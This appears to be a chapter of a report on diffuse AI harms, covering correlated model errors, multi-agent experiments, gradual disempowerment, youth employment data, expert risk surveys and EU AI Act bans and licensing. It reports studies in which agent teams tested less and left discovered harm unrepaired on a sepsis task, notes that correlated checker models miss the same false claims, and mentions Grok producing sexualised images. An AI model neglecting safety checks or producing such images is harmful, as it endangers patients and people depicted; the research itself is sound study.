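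Hedden and Raghavan think critics overstate the problem of exclusion. If employers have 90 jobs for 100 candidates, ten people are left without work whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, so monoculture changes who is unemployed but not how many. A candidate whom one firm ranks second may get the next job, because the top candidate has taken the first. Discrimination may also be easier to find in one algorithm than in many that interact.

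This is a good argument where the number of places is fixed, but a weaker one where nobody else gains from the error. A wrong answer about one patient's drug dose doesn't help another patient get a right one, and a benefits office that wrongly refuses a disabled man doesn't normally pass his payment to the next person. Even in hiring, where somebody else gets the job, a wrongful rejection harms the person rejected.

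### How often current models make the same mistake

Employers could avoid a monoculture by buying different models, but only if those models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

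The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of the people left out were presumably poor candidates. When the researchers simulated the whole labour market, the people who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms shared one model.

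Newer models still tend to fail on the same questions. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). That is more than twice the rate the pairwise correlations predicted, though 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

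A standard formula converts correlation into a number of independent opinions. If *k* models' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, their combined judgement is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models graded the same items with an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. As *k* grows, the value approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand such models would be worth fewer than 2.6. For estimates of unknown quantities by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts 30 answers from different models at 1.65 independent ones.

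People also share errors, but perhaps less than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, including the older GPT-4o, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

This matters for safeguards because developers often use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

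$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates on false claims. If both rates are 20% and the correlation is 0.36, both models miss 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In the researchers' own tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by about that much, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal states, and rose slightly with another. Buying the checker from a different company may therefore help much less than buying a more accurate one.

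Some of the measured overlap in models' errors may come from the tests. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their shared errors was a preference for certain answer letters. Little of that pattern remained without one small model. But multiple choice can also hide shared failures, because with enough models, one will guess correctly. When Chen asked a set of science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same question more often.

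Training can make models both better and more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between pairs of invented job applicants, testing each model before and after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the increase probably came from agreement about qualifications, since post-training made the models better at matching people to jobs. But post-training also made eight of the ten less likely to choose older applicants, and afterward the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on race, sex and age. A provider that audits one of those eight models could find its shift against older applicants, but not that the other seven had shifted the same way.

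### When AI agents meet

Agents can also cause harm through their effects on one another. Identical agents have trouble even dividing up work. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services without seeing one another's choices. The services could have completed eight jobs if the agents had split up correctly. But all nine had the same information, and when they drew the same sensible conclusion from it, they all chose one service and left the other idle.

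*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people. In its 77 scenarios, users share something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or the last slots before a software release. In one version, a single agent served everybody. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another.

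The separate agents did worse on average in all four settings. In the computing budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. As teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders and bookings, one user had a specific request, sometimes for a medical reason, such as needing to eat early because of medication. This request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had it in view when it acted in only 47% to 67% of cases.

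These failures were often fixable. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 46%. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. So separate agents don't necessarily do worse than a single agent. But someone has to write the rules for the shared space, and strangers' agents may meet where no one has written any. Using a single agent for everyone is also difficult, because it needs everyone's private information and has to decide whose request matters most.

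Sharing a goal doesn't solve the problem. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight programmer agents built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because meeting the first target meant treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 in the test, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average. The researchers could then see which goal each group sacrificed.

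Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent running on the same model. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points lower with two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a new team will behave.

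Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to repair harm they found. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead and having the manager write a safety specification worked best. All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks forced a conflict between goals that is absent from many real projects.

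Both studies measured behaviour in simulations. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, from December 2025, is more speculative. It uses scenarios to look for emergent risks, which nobody could deduce from one component alone. In its electricity-grid scenario, some trading agents follow one another and make prices swing, while others keep prices high without agreeing to. As a hypothetical example of herding, 100,000 home batteries might all start charging the moment electricity gets cheap. Each battery would save its owner money, but together they could overload the local network. The scenarios help identify what to test for, but they don't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

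### Could slow damage end in catastrophe?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes an "accumulative" route to AI catastrophe. Manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption each weaken society a little, and they make one another worse. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. Most discussion of AI catastrophe focuses instead on a sudden event, such as a powerful system escaping human control.

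Whether small harms add up to a catastrophe depends mainly on how fast society repairs the damage. Suppose AI adds *h* units of damage a year, and institutions repair a share *r* of all outstanding damage each year. The total stops growing when repairs equal new damage, at *h*/*r*. With one new unit a year and 10% repaired, it levels off at 10 units. If society can withstand 15 units, small harms alone will never destroy it. But if the damage also weakens the courts, newspapers and agencies that make repairs, and *r* falls to 5%, the total rises toward 20 units, which is more than society can withstand. Accumulative catastrophe therefore requires a low breaking point or a falling repair rate, and nobody has measured either.

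*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) needs no collapse at all. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them: firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it, and competitors put pressure on anyone who refuses. Losses in one area also spread, since wealth can buy political influence. People could end up with little say over their future although no AI system ever tried to seize power. (The next section covers the evidence on jobs and politics.)

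One objection is that people would still own the companies and have the vote. Norway's government draws a large income from oil, which needs few workers, and still serves its citizens well. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and many other oil states treat their people badly, so the example mostly shows that strong institutions have to come first. Another objection is that reliable AI agents could warn their users, negotiate for them and help them organise. That could help a lot, but in the experiments, agents that served individual users often produced poor results for the group. These results give some reason for doubt, although the mismanagement of a computing budget is weak evidence about what would happen to a civilisation.

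Slow change also leaves time to notice and correct mistakes, which a sudden catastrophe would not. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will have less power to make corrections by the time the need is obvious. This worry is hard to disprove, because a prosperous society that relies on AI looks much the same early on whether or not it is losing control. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

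Some precautions are worth taking even if the theory is wrong. For example, a benefits office could decide cases without its AI system for a week each year. If its staff can no longer decide cases on their own, the office can no longer reject the system's decisions, and it would be better to find that out while some of the people who used to do the work can still teach the others.

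## Harm to society with no single victim or cause

In the hiring example, someone with all the records could in principle list every applicant the program wrongly rejected. But if voters stop trusting election results, or a profession stops taking on trainees, it may be impossible to identify who was harmed, what they lost, and which product caused it.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

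*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), an article on EU law, sorts AI's harms by whose interests they damage. One example is a biased facial recognition system. If police use it and wrongly stop a Black man, he suffers an individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of the harms to all the people of colour it discriminates against, who may be strangers to one another. The system also causes societal harm by damaging the interest that everyone, including people it never scans, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

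Her second example is a campaign that uses personal data to manipulate voters, which affects even people who never saw its messages. In the third, officials rely on a program to allocate benefits or detect fraud. A wrong decision harms the individual claimant. If the officials can't judge whether the program's answer is justified, they also become harder to hold to account, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with the office.

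### Is societal harm more than a sum?

Smuha holds that societal harm goes beyond the sum of individual interests. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, and a campaign uses AI-written lies to switch 15,000 votes from candidate A to candidate B. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin moves by 30,000. B wins by 10,000 if A would otherwise have won by 20,000, but A still wins if the original margin was 2 million. The 15,000 voters suffer the same deception in both cases, so adding up the harm to them can't show whether the lies changed who won.

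A sceptic would answer that this sum leaves out the other 9,985,000 voters. When B wins, they also get a government that the country would not otherwise have chosen, and counting their losses makes the two cases different again. Because society consists of people, it is hard to see how it could be worse off unless some of them were.

The sceptic's reply is convincing, but it requires a very broad idea of loss. If the stolen election produced a better government, everyone might be richer and safer. The sceptic would then have to count the loss of self-government as a harm to people who may not know they have lost it. So societal harm clearly includes more than the harm to people a system deals with directly, though it may not exceed the harm to everyone combined. That is still a problem for risk assessment, because assessors usually consider only the people who use a system and those it makes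 decisions about.

### Why an assessment of one product misses it

Complaints can alert a provider to harm it overlooked, but societal harm often produces no complaints. Smuha gives several reasons. People may not know what a system did to them, or their own loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. They may also have agreed to the practice because they get something from it. A woman who gives an app her data in return for a free service consents only for herself, but the company can use what it learns from her to target a man who never consented.

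There is also no baseline, meaning a record of what would have happened without the product. An assessor can compare a program's reading of a foreign diploma with the correct reading, but she can't compare a country that has chatbots with the same country without them. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, a political consultancy turned out to have used data from millions of Facebook profiles to target voters. Smuha cites the scandal as evidence that such targeting can be used to shape political opinions, but nobody has established that it changed an election result. The test of chatbots before the 2026 US midterms measured how often they gave wrong answers about voting, not how many people failed to vote as a result.

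When many products contribute to a harm, each provider may be able to show that its own product made no difference. Suppose a local newspaper closes if it loses 30% of its readers, and five AI products that summarise the news each take 8%. Together they take 40%, so the newspaper closes. If any one of the products had not existed, the loss would still have been 32%, so each provider can truthfully say that the newspaper would have closed anyway. Smuha finds the same "many hands" problem inside a single system, where components from different suppliers interact, and inside an organisation, where many employees contribute to one decision.

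The harm may also take years to appear. Local officials might become more careless once no reporter attends their meetings, and by then the providers will have replaced all five products. Smuha's proposed remedies, which come from environmental law, include public monitoring and rights that people can use without proving a personal loss. (A later section covers them.)

### Young people's jobs as a test case

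Economists can at least count jobs, so employment should be one of the easier cases. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up the work. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is therefore

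$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} - 1 \approx -0.19$$

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. This gap shows the effect of AI only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. The researchers don't claim that they would have, and they describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

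Some evidence suggests that AI is involved. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, though a slump in those occupations would probably have affected them too. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, not where they use it to support their work. The gap also kept growing after interest rates peaked, and adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes it.

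Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young people's employment differs by about 18 percentage points between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to about 8, and the margin of error includes zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

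The less exposed jobs may also be an imperfect comparison. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47. Some of the four extra workers in less exposed jobs may have taken them because they couldn't get an exposed job. If, at the extreme, this were true of all four, less exposed jobs would not have grown without AI, and the true shortfall in exposed jobs would be 11% instead of 19%.

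A general hiring freeze could also look like an effect of AI, since young people are hit hardest when firms stop recruiting. The gap in the ADP sample did come from reduced hiring, and young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the sample for that age group is smaller and less stable.

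ADP's customers include a disproportionate number of large firms and jobs exposed to AI, and the employment gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. Part of it comes from the Census Bureau's recent revisions to one of the surveys.

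### Why the French and Canadian results look different

The Stanford study counts people in jobs, while *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, counts people entering and leaving them. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, which reports the post's figures, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, against 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed.

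A large fall in hiring can therefore leave the number of employees almost unchanged. Suppose 100,000 young people work in exposed jobs, and 30,000 join and 30,000 leave each year (invented figures). If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, then 21,600 join and 23,100 leave. Employment drops by only 1.5% in a year, yet 8,400 fewer young people get a new job. People looking for these jobs find it much harder to get one, while those already employed hardly notice.

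Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because the study compares firms rather than occupations and includes staff of all ages. The other firms are also a poor guide to what employment would be without AI. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, based on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms. If a firm that uses AI heavily takes customers from a competitor, the competitor may also be the one that cuts jobs.

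MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. That finding doesn't rule out a small effect or one limited to a few occupations. Canadian youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause. In France, hiring fell in the least exposed jobs too, but it fell almost four times as much in the most exposed ones, and a wider cause doesn't explain that difference.

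Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but also reports that young people are finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields while employment among older workers rises. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) compare changes within the same firm, which removes the effect of firm-wide shocks such as losing a big customer. They find that early-career employment fell after 2022 in the United States and the EU, and fell more in the more exposed groups.

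Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Remote work is another possible explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that it makes firms less keen to hire young people, perhaps because beginners are harder to train remotely. But in the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from about 18 points to 15.

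AI has probably reduced the number of first jobs in some occupations, but the size of the effect is uncertain and could be well below 19%. Even if the exact figure were known, nobody could tell from it which product was responsible. The provider of a coding assistant might learn that many of its customers each hired one fewer trainee and dismissed nobody. The provider would not know who would have got those jobs, and neither would the people who missed out.

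### What 272 experts expect

Researchers sometimes ask experts to estimate harms that nobody can measure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

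Without new safeguards, the experts rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe risks, each averaging 3.49 out of 5. The centralisation of power averaged 3.47 and false information 3.44, but these differences are far too small to make the order meaningful. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic safeguards, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), and unemployment with inequality and the centralisation of power (11% each).

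Three of those five are harms to society of the kind Smuha describes. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on models can't resolve the structural causes of such risks, because those causes lie in markets and in who gets the benefits. The answers give this argument only modest support. The estimate for competition between developers fell from 17% to 7% with pragmatic safeguards, although competition is a structural problem too. The 10% line is also arbitrary, as the researchers say, and a slight change in the definitions could move a risk across it.

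Catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, so a small rise in unemployment across rich countries could exceed it. A 12% chance of a weapons catastrophe and an 11% chance of an unemployment catastrophe may therefore describe very different events. The figures also cannot be combined into an overall chance of at least one catastrophe. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give 85%, but the risks overlap and the researchers did not ask about that total.

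The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power, where there is little historical evidence. They also disagreed about responsibility, for example whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for harm further down the supply chain. More data wouldn't settle the disagreement about responsibility, which is partly about values. They mostly agreed that users and the public are the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose models and governments should carry most of the responsibility. Their top three concerns varied widely, and even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, received only 27%.

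The ranking reflects the opinions of people who chose to answer a survey about AI risk, 79% of whom work in Europe or North America. Experts in a subject often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. The study also didn't define "pragmatic" safeguards, so one expert may have pictured strict licensing and another a few voluntary tests. The ranking is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it can't show how often these harms will occur or which safeguards would prevent them.

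### Environmental harm beyond the data centre

Environmental damage is the harm of this kind that people most often mismeasure, because they leave out AI's wider effects. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption, which covers only direct resource use. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment from December 2025, separates direct use from the wider effects of building AI into the economy. It traces these effects from the conditions that shape AI development, through the mechanisms that amplify damage, to the consequences for nature and people. Its case studies, based on expert interviews, cover agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management.

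The emissions an AI system enables can far exceed those from the electricity it uses. Suppose an oil company's AI system uses 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, emitting about 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and helps the company extract 100,000 more barrels of oil. Burning a barrel releases roughly 0.43 tonnes, so the extra oil releases 43,000 tonnes, more than 100 times as much as the electricity. Some of that oil will replace oil from other producers. If they cut their output by 75,000 barrels, the net increase is 25,000 barrels, or about 10,750 tonnes, which is still about 27 times the emissions from the electricity. Moving the system to a wind-powered data centre would remove only the 400 tonnes from the electricity.

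Wider effects can also be good, but the benefits are easy to overestimate. Suppose AI plans better routes for delivery vans and cuts the fuel used per delivery by 10%. If cheaper delivery leads people to order 15% more, total fuel use rises to 0.90 × 1.15, or 103.5% of what it was. If they order only 5% more, it falls to 94.5%. An assessor would need to know how customers respond to lower prices, which she can't learn by testing the software. According to the assessment, such effects are hard to quantify, so it is more useful for identifying where harm might occur than for estimating how much.

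### Harm, or ordinary change?

Many people would say that most of this is not harm from a product. Spreadsheets took over much of bookkeeping clerks' work, and hardly anyone thinks their makers should have assessed that as a safety risk. On this view, a provider that had to answer for every such change could never sell anything useful. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's economic department, compares unease about AI to unease about earlier technological revolutions. AI can replace workers, but higher productivity can also increase demand for labour, and the department considers the net effect uncertain.

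Smuha's definition gives this objection some support, because she counts only a "wrongful" setback to an interest as harm. A firm that hires fewer trainees because software is cheaper normally violates nobody's rights, so a shortage of first jobs may not be societal harm in her sense, however painful. But the objection fails for biased policing and for lies that swing an election, which are wrong whatever technology people use.

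Even where nobody has done wrong, an overall gain can hide serious losses. If AI makes 100 people €1,000 better off and ten people €5,000 worse off, society gains €50,000, but the ten are still poorer unless somebody compensates them. Power looms eventually made cloth cheaper for nearly everyone, while the earnings of Britain's hand-loom weavers collapsed. A government can decide to help people in that position without calling their loss a harm or proving that a machine was defective. (Taxes and support for displaced workers come later.)

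The objection is strongest on causation. A provider can't predict national employment or the next election, and a duty to do so would mostly produce guesswork. But governments have dealt with diffuse harm without tracing it to individual products. Doctors could not show which car's exhaust had damaged a particular child's brain, but researchers could measure lead in the blood of whole populations, and governments took lead out of petrol. This case was unusually easy because refiners could replace the additive and drivers lost little. An AI system that deprives one person of a first job may help another do her job better, and nobody has found a way to remove only the first effect.

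## Bans and licences where fixing the technology is not enough

Governments that took lead out of petrol eventually banned the additive. Most AI law instead lets a company sell a product once someone accepts the remaining risk. In the 2023 law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski calls this approach risk regulation and argues that choosing it is itself a policy decision.

Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use the technology. Kaminski borrows the term "techno-correctionist" from Jessica Eaglin, another legal scholar, for the habit of repairing a system without asking whether anyone should use it. In the hiring example, the provider worked out how to cut wrongful rejections from 400 to 100, but no step required anyone to ask whether a chain of shops should rank people by computer at all. A provider can abandon a system if it concludes that the residual risk is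 too high, but it makes that decision itself and loses sales if it does so.

The approach also favours harms that people can count. A provider will record a hundred wrongful rejections in its file, but probably not the despair of someone who never learns why nobody will interview her. Kaminski adds that the people overlooked in this way are typically marginalised already. A limit of 150 in a technical document looks like an engineering decision, but somebody chose it and could have chosen 50. Risk regulation also rarely compensates injured people, and it lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. A company that loses in court learns of a harm it missed and has a reason to fix it.

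Kaminski distinguishes four models of risk regulation, which differ in how binding they are and whom a company has to answer to. The first is a heavily quantitative model that American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s. An agency using it for hiring programs would estimate the months of lost work itself. The second, found in the US National Environmental Policy Act, uses assessment as democratic oversight, so the public would see the study and could comment before any decision. The third, a "UK version", directs a regulator's limited staff to the riskiest activities. The fourth is enterprise risk management, such as NIST's voluntary framework, which mostly leaves the work to the organisation. The AI Act seems to mix the last two, since it sorts systems into tiers by risk and then lets most providers assess the risks themselves.

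In her Lawfare summary, *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she writes that risk regulation seems a good fit for AI in many ways, because AI harms tend to be systemic, occur at scale and have causes that are hard to prove in court. Courts also struggle with AI harms that haven't happened yet. But she objects that lawmakers rely too heavily on impact assessments and neglect other tools, from precautionary bans to class actions.

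Kaminski was writing about the draft AI Act, and the final version fills some of the gaps. It bans eight practices instead of four, requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and gives people a right to complain to an authority and to have certain decisions explained. It still does not provide compensation for people injured by AI systems.

### How Article 5 bans a practice

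Article 5 of the AI Act lists the banned practices. For most of them, it forbids placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so both providers and deployers can break the rule.

Suppose the maker of the hiring program adds a feature that judges from a video interview whether an applicant is nervous. Article 5 forbids systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend this to job applicants. The maker can't make the feature legal by showing that it is right 99% of the time, or that the residual risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

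Few of the bans are this simple. The ban on manipulative techniques covers only those that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Police may use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, if a court or an independent authority approves. Lawmakers did much of the weighing when they wrote the list of bans, but somebody still has to decide whether a given harm is "significant".

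### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. An EU ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026, together with a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the nudification ban to the outrage over Grok's images. Members of the European Parliament proposed adding the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which lawmakers were already negotiating, and the member states agreed in May. The ban began to apply less than a year after the first wave of Grok images, which is very fast for EU law.

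*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, calls the ban rushed and points out that the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. The paper also objects to the rest of the amendment. Postponing the duties for high-risk systems gives providers a reason to sell early, because a system on the market before 2 December 2027 may escape the full duties unless someone substantially modifies it. A chain of shops could buy the hiring program in November 2027 and keep using it for years.

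*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule by offering either a system whose purpose is to make such material, or a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make the material.

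For a general chatbot, the ban still depends on risk management. The recitals (the explanatory part of a law) in the amendment's official text treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendment through Parliament, called the result an outright ban, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, stresses that the amendment is not a blanket ban on image generators. McNamara's description fits an app built to undress people in images, but a company that adds an image tool to a chatbot has something closer to an ordinary safety duty, backed by a very large fine.

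Grok still produced sexualised images for most prompts when Reuters retested it in late January, so xAI could hardly have called the outcome unforeseeable. But many of the images that caused the outrage and led to the ban showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the ban may not cover them. Its recitals exclude partial nudity in which no intimate parts are visible, unless the image shows explicit activity.

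National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and the AI Office can supervise a system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. For a two-person nudification site that takes in €1 million a year, the maximum is €70,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)).

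Small sites matter because they host most of the material. For *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief published in October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members, to sexual deepfakes. These counts rely partly on weak evidence, such as search results that remain after a page has gone. But eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 members had pages that showed their name and portrait or biography next to a link to an AI generation tool. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these "gateway" pages, which don't generate anything themselves, and the misuse of models whose weights anyone can download.

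The ban also doesn't remove existing pictures, as INHOPE notes. It probably doesn't cover a pupil who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph either, because the Act's general definition of a deployer excludes private use, so criminal law has to deal with such cases. EDRi complains that companies in the EU can still export systems that the Act bans within the EU.

### Licences

A ban prohibits a technology unless an exception applies, while a licensing rule prohibits it until the provider persuades an authority to allow it. The AI Act lets the provider of a hiring program certify its own compliance and start selling, and an authority that disagrees has to find the program and act. If a licence were required, the program would stay off the market while the authority decided, so delays would hurt the provider instead of job applicants.

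Medicines are the most familiar example of licensing. A manufacturer submits trial results to show the drug's quality, safety and effectiveness for a particular use. The regulator approves the drug for that use if the benefits outweigh the risks, and can later restrict, suspend or revoke the approval. When patients badly need a drug but the evidence is incomplete, the EU can grant a one-year conditional licence. The manufacturer has to renew it and finish the missing studies.

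A conditional licence would suit the hiring program. The authority might allow it for shelf-stacking jobs in three cities, on condition that the provider follow up 500 rejected applicants and report how many deserved an interview. The licence would lapse if the provider didn't report or if too many of those applicants had deserved one. The follow-up would produce evidence on missed harm that providers currently have little reason to collect.

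Withdrawing a licence can be slow, however. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company run a further trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. An automatic expiry date helps because the company then has to justify keeping the drug on the market and gains nothing by delaying the decision.

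Aviation shows how much evidence a licence can require. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* bound, proving this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or a century for 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Manufacturers instead analyse how each part fails and add backups that fail independently. Computer scientists can't yet do this for AI models, whose errors are far from independent. An authority that copied the aviation standard would have to refuse every advanced model or accept much weaker evidence. Licensing also left residual harm in aviation. American regulators had let Boeing carry out much of the certification of its 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before authorities around the world grounded it.

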